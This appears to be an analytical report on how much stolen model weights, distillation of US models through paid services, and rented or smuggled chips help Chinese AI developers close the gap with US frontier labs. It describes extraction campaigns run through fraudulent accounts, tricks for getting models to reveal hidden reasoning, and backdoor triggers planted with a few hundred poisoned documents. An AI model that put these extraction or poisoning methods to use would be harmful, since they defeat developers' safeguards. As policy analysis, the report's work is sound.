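Finally, engineers could study the weights to learn how the US company designed its model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that they would learn the architecture but little else. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief could ask it about the company's methods. A reader replied that current models probably don't contain such secrets.

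### What the weights leave out

A developer needs much more than weights to make the next model:

- **Training data.** The weights store what the model learned from its data, but nobody can recover the whole collection from them.
- **Training code.** This includes the programs that filter data, divide the work among thousands of chips and set tasks for reinforcement learning.
- **Failed experiments.** The finished model shows which design the company chose, but not the alternatives it tried or why it dropped them.
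- **Staff know-how.** Engineers know how to spot a training run that is going wrong and what to do about it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen methods. Weights give the thief a capability they can use immediately, while a better training method can improve every model they train later. For example, someone who had learned early how to train models on human feedback could have made each of their own models more useful, but would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to build a finished chatbot.

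The same report gives a rough idea of what methods are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, learning seven months' worth of a rival's methods would be like having

2^(7/8) ≈ 1.8 times as many chips for training.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights do reveal some of these methods. Banerjee thinks an intruder would probably take code and documents too, so his low estimate of what the weights alone reveal may understate what a developer would gain from a successful intrusion.

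### How many chips each use would need

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. US developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, but K3's size is a useful example. Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, such a model takes up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Suppose a server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. Three servers could hold the model, with about 500 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. At 8 bits per weight, the model would need five servers.

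The number of servers then depends on how much text the developer wants. The table assumes that a group of three servers writes 3,000 tokens a second across all its requests, or about 259 million a day. The true speed could easily be several times higher or lower, and the larger server numbers would fall or rise in proportion.

| Use | Tokens | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, 2 million tokens each per day | 200 million a day | 3 |
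| 800,000 training examples of 10,000 tokens each | 8 billion in total | 3 for a month |
| Chatbot with 10 million daily users, 5,000 tokens each | 50 billion a day | about 580 |
| 200,000 copies doing research nonstop, 50 tokens a second each | 864 billion a day | 10,000 |

The second row uses the number of examples DeepSeek trained its small model on. The last row takes the number of copies from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025 about a race between US and Chinese developers.

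Training the model further takes more memory than running it. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 45 terabytes for a model of K3's size. That would fill 70 of these servers, not counting working memory. LoRA, which Chinese military researchers used on Llama, needs far less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning also requires extra computation because the model has to attempt each problem many times.

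Chip limits would therefore barely hinder a developer that wanted to study the model's design, run a few copies or produce a modest set of training examples. They would make extensive further training harder, and would matter most for running a public service or large-scale automated research. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

### How long a stolen lead would last

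Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, and steals the best US model on the day of its release. It draws level at once. If it can't improve the stolen model, it falls a month further behind with every month that passes. Its own programme continues as before and after seven months produces a model just as good as the stolen one. From then on, the theft makes no difference. In this simple case,

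lag in months = time since the theft or 7, whichever is smaller.

The lag averages 3.5 months over those seven months, half of what it would have been. The table compares this case with one in which the developer steals the newest US model every six months and one in which it builds on the first stolen model at 80 percent of the US rate of progress.

| Months after first theft | Lag after one theft | Lag with a theft every six months | Lag if it builds on the model |
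|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 7 | 0 | 2.4 |

Repeated theft would keep the average lag at three months, but the first theft might make the next one harder. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance because the US company will notice and tighten its security. Banerjee mentions the same possibility, though he wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances.

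The last column shows why it matters so much whether the developer can build on the stolen model. If the developer improved it at 80 percent of US speed, it would take almost three years to fall seven months behind again. Chinese developers' lag has been roughly steady, so they have recently improved about as fast as US developers. They might be slower if they started from a stolen model, however, because a developer at the frontier has fewer proven methods to copy. They would also have to continue developing another company's model without that company's data and code.

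Stealing a model before its release would give a longer advantage. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. If a developer seven months behind US releases had stolen that version on the first day staff could use it, the developer's own programme would have needed about eight and a half months to catch up.

A model that speeds up AI research could have a more lasting effect. Suppose a new US model makes its developer's research 1.5 times as fast. The next table shows how far behind the Chinese developer would be, measured in months of progress at the old speed. In the third column, the stolen model speeds up the Chinese developer's research by the same amount. In the fourth, a chip shortage halves the gain, so the Chinese developer's research runs 1.25 times as fast.

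| Months after theft | No theft | Theft, full speed-up | Theft, half the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 13 | 7 | 10 |

The stolen model now goes out of date faster, because US progress has sped up. But after a year the Chinese developer is 7 months of progress behind (10 if it lacks chips) instead of 13. The theft has slowed the gap's growth but hasn't closed it for good, because the US developer still has the same model and can use it just as well.

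### The case for a large acceleration

Ro Khanna makes the strongest claim, warning in his letters that one theft could wipe out the US lead. This would be true on the day of the theft if all that mattered was which models each country could run. It would stay true only if the Chinese developer could train the model further at close to US speed, or kept stealing new ones. As Alper describes the letters, Khanna doesn't explain how the developer would do either.

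Nevo and colleagues argue more carefully, drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts. They show convincingly that running a stolen model costs far less than training one. In 2024 they estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, generating the 8 billion tokens of training examples in the table above would have cost less than $40,000. Stolen weights would therefore be useful both for running the model and for training other models on its output. But the report is mainly about preventing misuse, and it doesn't estimate how many months a rival developer would gain.

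*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which stolen weights would speed up Chinese AI research. In mid-2026, a Chinese developer called DeepCent is about six months behind a US company called OpenBrain. Stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1 model would speed up Chinese research by almost 50 percent. Chinese spies instead steal its successor, Agent-2, in February 2027. OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2 and uses it to triple the pace of its progress on algorithms.

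DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power and needs a month or so to get its mix of chips working nearly as efficiently as OpenBrain's. By March, OpenBrain has used thousands of copies of Agent-2 to develop Agent-3. So even in this scenario, the stolen model is soon out of date, and it is useful to DeepCent mainly for research. The theft also has drawbacks for DeepCent, since the US responds by launching cyberattacks on it and adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

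The scenario illustrates well how theft could matter, but it isn't evidence that theft would matter this much, because most of the effect depends on speed-ups that the writers assumed. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also has DeepCent steal Agent-2 when DeepCent is over six months behind, but it borrows the companies and the model from the earlier scenario, so it adds no independent support.

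### The case for a limited effect

Banerjee expects most thefts to be worth less. He argues that a thief couldn't make much money by selling access to the stolen model, because companies such as OpenAI have more chips and lower costs. The thief might try to sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up research. If a model made research five times as fast, for example, he thinks stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a trailing country to overtake the leader.

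The hardware arithmetic supports his point about selling access, since a large public service needs hundreds of servers. His view that thieves would learn little about the design also fits the list of what weights leave out. In the fivefold example, though, the US developer would have the same speed-up, so the thief could overtake it only by using the model better, for example with more chips, or if the US developer slowed down.

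Banerjee's list doesn't include using the stolen model as a teacher to train other models. This is a serious omission, because that use needs few chips and lets a developer benefit without publishing the stolen model. He notes that if a thief released a US company's model, the company could recognize it, for instance by having trained it in advance to respond to a secret phrase.

Lohn calls China's incentives to steal US AI "mixed". He thinks US companies are racing to build the most capable models at almost any cost, while China is trying to get its models used as widely as possible. Free models that are good enough for most purposes already serve that goal. The Chinese government may also be wary of foreign technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. And it may worry that a US developer has hidden a trigger that changes a model's behavior. Researchers have shown that as few as 250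 documents in the training data can create such a trigger.

These reasons apply to some uses more than others. A hidden trigger would be a serious risk if the Chinese government ran a stolen model in important systems, or if a company built its next product on it. The risk is smaller for engineers who study the weights on an isolated computer. The fear of being cut off hardly applies, because stolen weights would keep working on Chinese servers whatever the US company did, although updates would stop. Because China wants to reach many users, a stolen model would be most useful for its outputs, which a Chinese company could use to train a new model and publish it as its own.

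Lohn's argument shows that a six-month lag may bother the Chinese government less than many Americans assume, but he still thinks that China may want to steal weights. His argument doesn't establish how much a developer would gain from stolen weights.

### Why withheld models are more tempting

When a US company offers a model as a service, anyone who can open an account can test it and train another model on its answers. Stealing the weights would make that training more convenient and remove the safety limits, but a Chinese developer can already get much of the model's ability through the service. Anthropic, however, gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Lohn argues that China would have to steal that model to find out what it could do.

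The model was also unusually useful to a government. Lohn points to its ability to find security flaws. An intelligence service could run enough copies for this work on a small number of servers. He adds that companies with such models hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which a thief would have to steal separately because they aren't part of the weights.

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* says a group of unauthorized users reportedly reached Mythos Preview on launch day through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Such access doesn't provide the model's weights, but a rival could use it to test the model and collect some answers until the company noticed. So even when a company limits a model to selected customers, a rival may still be able to learn from it without stealing the weights.

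The value of a withheld model can also fade quickly. GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench a little over four months after Mythos Preview launched. On that kind of task, a Chinese developer that stole Mythos Preview in April would have been ahead of China's best open-weight model for only about four months. A lead that short could still matter a great deal to an intelligence service, which might need only a few weeks to use the flaws it found with the model.

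### How well US developers protect their weights

RAND defines its five security levels by the attackers that a company's defenses should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state groups in most of their standard operations |
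| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

For one kind of attack, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur had less than a 20 percent chance of success and the most capable state more than an 80 percent chance. RAND considered security level five impossible at the time and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and introduce. The experts interviewed for the report disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for level three would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

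Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said publicly that they were "not even fully" at level three, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

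Anthropic also acknowledged in August that its defenses were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. Companies have little reason to exaggerate their own weaknesses, so this is probably the best evidence that a capable state could steal frontier weights, though it doesn't show that one has.

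Developers' plans call for better protection as models improve. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security level two for some models and roughly level four for models that can do AI research almost without people, but it lacks the details that would make the plan credible. In the lag model, the theft of a model that can do such research would also have the most lasting effect. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out requirements for level five, but its publication doesn't mean that any company meets them.

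Better security may require companies to cut systems off from outside networks and let fewer employees see sensitive research, which ProtoThema reports could slow development. A 5 percent slowdown would set the US back about 0.6 months each year. These delays would accumulate, while the effect of a single theft fades if the thief can't build on the model. Strict security is therefore easier to justify for models that speed up research or could do serious harm in the wrong hands than for models whose main value is a few months' lead.

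## Copied outputs, chips and own research as explanations

Chinese developers could have stayed about seven months behind the US frontier without stealing any weights. They have very probably trained on US models' answers, they reportedly use smuggled and rented US chips, and they have made training cheaper through their own research. Nobody has measured how many months each of these takes off the gap. In late 2026, model answers and rented chips became harder to get at almost the same time, so the delays that followed don't show which of the two mattered more.

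### How distillation through a public service works

To distill a US model, a developer writes prompts that call for a skill it wants its own model to learn, such as repairing faulty code. It sends the prompts to the US company's service and collects the answers. It then removes the bad answers, for instance by testing whether the repaired code runs correctly, and trains its own model to predict the remaining answers fragment by fragment, as in pretraining.

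CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how developers can also have a US model write new training problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A good grader matters most for work that a simple program can't check, such as translating a large body of software into another programming language.

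A developer that holds the teacher's weights learns more from each answer. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent. The service returns only one of them, usually the first. With the weights, the developer can see all three and train the student to match them by minimizing

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum covers every possible next fragment. Without the weights, it would have to ask the same question about 475 times to estimate the 5 percent to within about one percentage point. In practice developers ask many different questions instead, which works but gives the student less information per answer.

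The weights also give access to the teacher's reasoning. US companies often hide the text a model writes while it works through a problem, because a rival could train on it. Someone who runs the model on their own servers can read all of this text. Customers of the service have to trick the model into revealing it or ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards, and the reconstruction may differ from the original.

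Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese customers buy it from resellers known as transfer stations. CNAS found that the largest Claude reseller on Chinese shopping platforms had completed over 50,000 transactions. One relay service lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, to cover accounts that US companies close.

### What US companies and agencies have alleged

The first accusations concerned DeepSeek. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. The usage records behind these claims are not public.

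On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about distillation. Yusuf Mahmood, a policy researcher who testified to the same committee in April, cited that letter and added that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. External data can come from many places, so this isn't an admission that DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after OpenAI's letter, gives more detail. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek (less than 1 percent of the total), 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax (almost four fifths).

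Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described its methods but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it used these findings in its campaign for tighter chip controls.

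The White House addressed the issue in an April 23 memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and tricking models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department then told its diplomats, in a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to raise the matter with foreign governments.

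In September, Anthropic raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot that month of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. If they did, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were reading Claude's answers. This could distort rankings that test a company's service, but not CAISI's tests of V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself.

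On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory that names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The agencies also listed the US models that each company had used. Moonshot had used 18, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

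Some details in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) don't match the models' release dates. It describes a DeepSeek campaign that fed the training of V3 and R1 and targeted, among others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 later still, so their answers can't have gone into the original V3 or R1, though DeepSeek could have used them for later versions.

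The agencies also said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it leaves out what DeepSeek spent on data from US models. They don't appear to have published a corrected figure. Zvi points out that the number covers only the computing for V3, but people compared it with everything that OpenAI and Anthropic spend.

None of these accusations involves a Chinese developer taking a US model's weights, though news reports can give that impression. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign groups "cracking into" US networks to extract models, but Kratsios himself describes the use of accounts, proxies and prompts. CNAS treats distillation as a way around the defenses US companies have built to protect their weights.

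### How Chinese companies and officials have replied

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said the claims were baseless. According to a translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry also said that distillation is a common way for models to learn from each other and that US companies' own reports show the companies "extensively distill Chinese models". It accused Washington of double standards and US companies of putting unfair geographical limits in their user agreements.

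The ministry rejected the label and the legal claim, but it didn't deny that Chinese companies had trained on Claude's or GPT's answers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

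The double-standards argument doesn't bear on whether distillation helped Chinese models, because a student model learns just as much from an answer with or without permission. The argument does have some force as a matter of fairness. DeepSeek's license allows US companies to distill its open-weight models, while Anthropic's terms forbid DeepSeek from distilling Claude.

Evidence from inside China makes it hard to doubt that training on another model's answers (distillation) is widespread there, and this evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's records or US intelligence. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on answers from ChatGPT and other US models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.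 CNAS cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation is common.

It is much less clear whether Beijing organized any of this. The US agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

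### How much text the companies collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The table uses this range to show an estimated token total for each company, alongside the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples.

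| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |

Divided equally among the three companies, the tokens would give each about 8 to 21 times as much data as R1's fine-tuning used. That is closer to one order of magnitude than to CNAS's claim that each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". The division wasn't equal, though, and the DeepSeek exchanges with Claude that Anthropic had detected by February came to less than R1's fine-tuning data.

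All these amounts are small compared with pretraining. Moonshot reported pretraining Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its exchanges with Claude would add 0.2 to 0.5 percent to that. With the same number of tokens per exchange, the September count of 200 million exchanges would come to 2 to 5 trillion tokens, but several companies shared them. Much of the text may also be repetition, because each exchange in agent work includes the earlier steps again.

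A small amount of text can still change a model a great deal if developers use it after pretraining. Pretraining text is mostly ordinary writing, and little of it shows someone solving a hard problem correctly from start to finish. In later training, developers use far fewer examples but choose them for the skill they want. R1 was fine-tuned on 6.4 billion tokens, 0.04 percent of the number used to pretrain K2. Moonshot could therefore have collected enough text from Claude for a whole stage of later training several times over, if enough of the answers were usable.

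### What experiments say about the benefit

DeepSeek has published some of the clearest numbers, from distilling its own models. Distillation roughly tripled the maths score of one of its small models, but that result doesn't show how much the model would have gained from other training. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compares the two approaches using copies of a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and scored 47.0 percent on a competition-maths exam. The other was trained on R1's answers and scored 72.6 percent. On PhD-level science questions, the first copy scored 55.0 percent and the second scored 62.1 percent.

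Copying can therefore work considerably better than trial and error when a small student model has a much stronger teacher. It's unclear how far this applies to Kimi K3, because K3 may be about as large as the Claude models it allegedly learned from, and a student model that is already strong has less to gain.

No comparable experiment exists for a frontier Chinese model. CNAS explains that someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the US models' answers and once without. Outsiders don't have the developer's base model, private training data or distilled data that this would require, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

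CNAS notes that Chinese models come close to US ones on software tests such as SWE-Bench Verified but fall behind on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, as CAISI found with V4 Pro. Distillation could produce this pattern if software skills are easier to copy, but so could a decision to use limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS argues from the companies' behavior that well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to so much trouble for nothing, and that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. But Zvi points out that Moonshot would distill Claude "even if it helped only a little". Collecting answers costs little compared with training a frontier model, so even a small benefit would justify it. The companies' persistence shows that they expect some gain, but not whether it is two weeks or six months.

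Having more exchanges with Claude doesn't seem to be enough to make a model good. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot and over 80 times as many as DeepSeek. But the ECI comparison covers seven dates between March 2025 and September 2026, and the best Chinese model was DeepSeek's on four of them and MiniMax's on none. DeepSeek may have collected more from other US models or escaped detection more often. If it did neither, something other than Claude's answers accounts for its lead over MiniMax.

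### The dispute over Kimi K3

K3 launched on July 16, 2026. Within days, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching US models so that the US companies would not notice. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers.

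Other researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Greenblatt's result is the only part of the case that outsiders could check. It makes some training on Claude's answers likely, but a model can pick up a name from a few examples, so the result is weak evidence of how much K3 learned from them.

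Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out, which limits what Fable could have contributed. A model of K3's size takes a long time to pretrain, so Moonshot had probably finished most of the pretraining before it could collect any of Fable's answers. It could still have used them in the last weeks of post-training. It could have used answers from older Claude models much earlier, and Anthropic's February report says that Moonshot collected such answers.

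Zvi calls K3 "somewhat distilled". He thinks distillation from Claude, and probably from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's gains but accounts for nowhere near all of them. He attributes many of the gains to K3's size, and notes that an unofficial early ECI estimate put K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. This is evidence against a sudden boost from Fable, but weaker evidence against distillation in general, because earlier models on the same line may also have learned from US models' answers.

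Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, went further and wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. He wrote this in the week of the launch, judging from how well K3 performed. His view is consistent with Zvi's. It is also compatible with Kratsios's accusation, since Moonshot could have both distilled Fable and done a great deal of original work. Kratsios himself wrote in April that distilled copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, which is consistent with Bakker's view.

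The disagreement is about how much distillation helped. If it shortened K3's lag by two weeks, US companies would make little difference to the lag by blocking it completely. If it shortened the lag by four months, K3 would otherwise have been about as far behind at release as Chinese models were in the worst periods of the past two years. Nothing published about K3 rules out either figure.

### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

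The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have got around the restrictions by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

Kratsios made one of the smuggling claims in July. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from China, and had also used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. He didn't publish the government information behind this claim or the distillation claim he made at the same time.

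Renting was legal until November 2026 and is better documented. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times. It had a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, but gave it up as the rules tightened, according to SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*. If one Blackwell chip costs $4 an hour to rent, $150 million pays for

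150 million ÷ 4 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 4,300 chips running for a year.

That would be a substantial resource for a company with about 300 employees. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argued in The Decoder in July that part of the export restrictions was pointless because chips were easy to rent abroad.

Domestic chips are a weaker substitute for Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion calculations a second at 4-bit precision, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running a model, or 25 times as many. The gap in memory speed is narrower. Rubin reads its memory about five times as fast, and memory speed often limits how quickly a large model can generate text.

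China could make up for slower chips by using more of them, but US export controls stop SMIC, its largest chipmaker, from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Chinese developers are switching to domestic chips anyway. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November that domestic chips would support all of the company's training.

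### Research and staff

Chinese developers have also found ways to do more with the chips they have, and they publish many of these methods. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, so each fragment takes about one eighteenth of the computation needed if V3 used them all. Google and others had built such models before, but DeepSeek showed how to train a very large one cheaply.

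Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights during training, needed about half as much computing power as the usual algorithm to reach the same performance. That saving equals about eight months of progress in methods at the average rate RAND reported. Muon didn't necessarily move China eight months closer to the frontier, because US companies can read the same paper and may already have had something as good.

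Some other claims are harder to verify. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, says Moonshot developed its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips. She thinks that a small company with good judgment can greatly reduce the computing power needed to make a frontier model, even if it can't afford to offer that model to many users.

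Somaia was answering SemiAnalysis, which had written a week earlier that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 came out a few days later. Patel then credited Moonshot's "extremely talented small team" and said that its research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data made up for much of the shortage of chips. His praise is more credible because his firm had just predicted the opposite, which gave him a reason to play down the result. But Moonshot admitted that K3 remained behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so SemiAnalysis may still be right about the frontier.

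A company's own research can explain why it does better than expected with few chips, but the effect of research is hard to separate from that of distillation. A team that saves months of work by having Claude grade its model's answers has more time and computing power left for new architectures. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Adding up the months gained from each source would therefore count some of them twice.

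### The tightening of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have cracked down harder on distillation since September 2026, SBS reports, citing the technology publication The Information. Chinese developers say that when a US model receives a suspicious question, it may give a shallower answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Some OpenAI models reportedly give worse answers to an account that asks too many questions in an hour. US agencies had recommended such measures in their September advisory and advised companies not to tell the suspected customer.

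A Chinese researcher also suspects that GPT-6 and the Fable models are made to use slightly unusual words to leave a statistical fingerprint in their answers. Employees of Chinese companies told The Information that it was becoming almost impossible to extract a leading US model's full reasoning. Some still try by having the US model and their own answer the same question, asking the US model to criticize and correct their model's answer, and repeating the process. According to GSMinfo, Moonshot has started using answers from Google's and Meta's models as well.

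Then the supply of rented chips shrank. On November 16 the US Commerce Department announced that overseas data centers would need a license to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. GSMinfo reports that the threshold is equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule took effect on November 19, with a 90-day grace period for existing providers.

Reports of delays followed within days. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that it might not appear until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One person estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027.

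The nine-month figure comes from the same weeks. SBS traces it to a single source, who told The Information about an estimate inside DeepSeek that the lag behind the best US models would grow from between three and six months to nine months if US companies blocked distillation completely. The estimate doesn't include the chip rules, although Tom's Hardware discusses both those rules and limits on distillation as reasons why Chinese models might fall further behind.

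If the estimate is right, distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months. This is the only public figure for this effect, and it comes from people who know what DeepSeek uses. But nobody has published how they arrived at it, and it assumes a shorter lag than CAISI or Epoch AI found. Adding three to six months to Epoch AI's average of seven would give a lag of 10 to 13 months without distillation.

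A shortage of chips could increase the lag by a similar amount by making releases less frequent. Suppose each new Moonshot model trails the frontier by five months at release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11.

| Time between releases | Lag at release | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
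|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 17 months | 11 months |

The longer interval adds three months to the average lag, even if each model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole if other companies released good models in between. So if the lag grew by three months in 2027, a loss of chips could explain it about as well as a loss of outputs from US models.

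Z.ai was already behind schedule when the chip rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused the initial delay. But companies may have lost access to chips earlier, since Moonshot pulled out of its Indonesian deal and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. However, large training runs also fall behind for ordinary technical reasons, and the anonymous sources may prefer to blame Washington rather than their own engineers.

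During the same autumn, US companies also released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis changed its index, a change that by itself put Chinese models slightly further behind. The two restrictions were also incomplete. Moonshot could still get answers from other US models and look for chips in Europe, and the rule did not fully apply to existing data centers until about mid-February 2027.

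To separate the two causes, researchers would need Chinese developers that had lost one resource and kept the other. DeepSeek comes closest, because it relies more on Huawei's chips than Moonshot does, so the rental rule should affect it less. But the two companies also differ in staff, methods and release schedules, and neither has published a major new model since the rule took effect.
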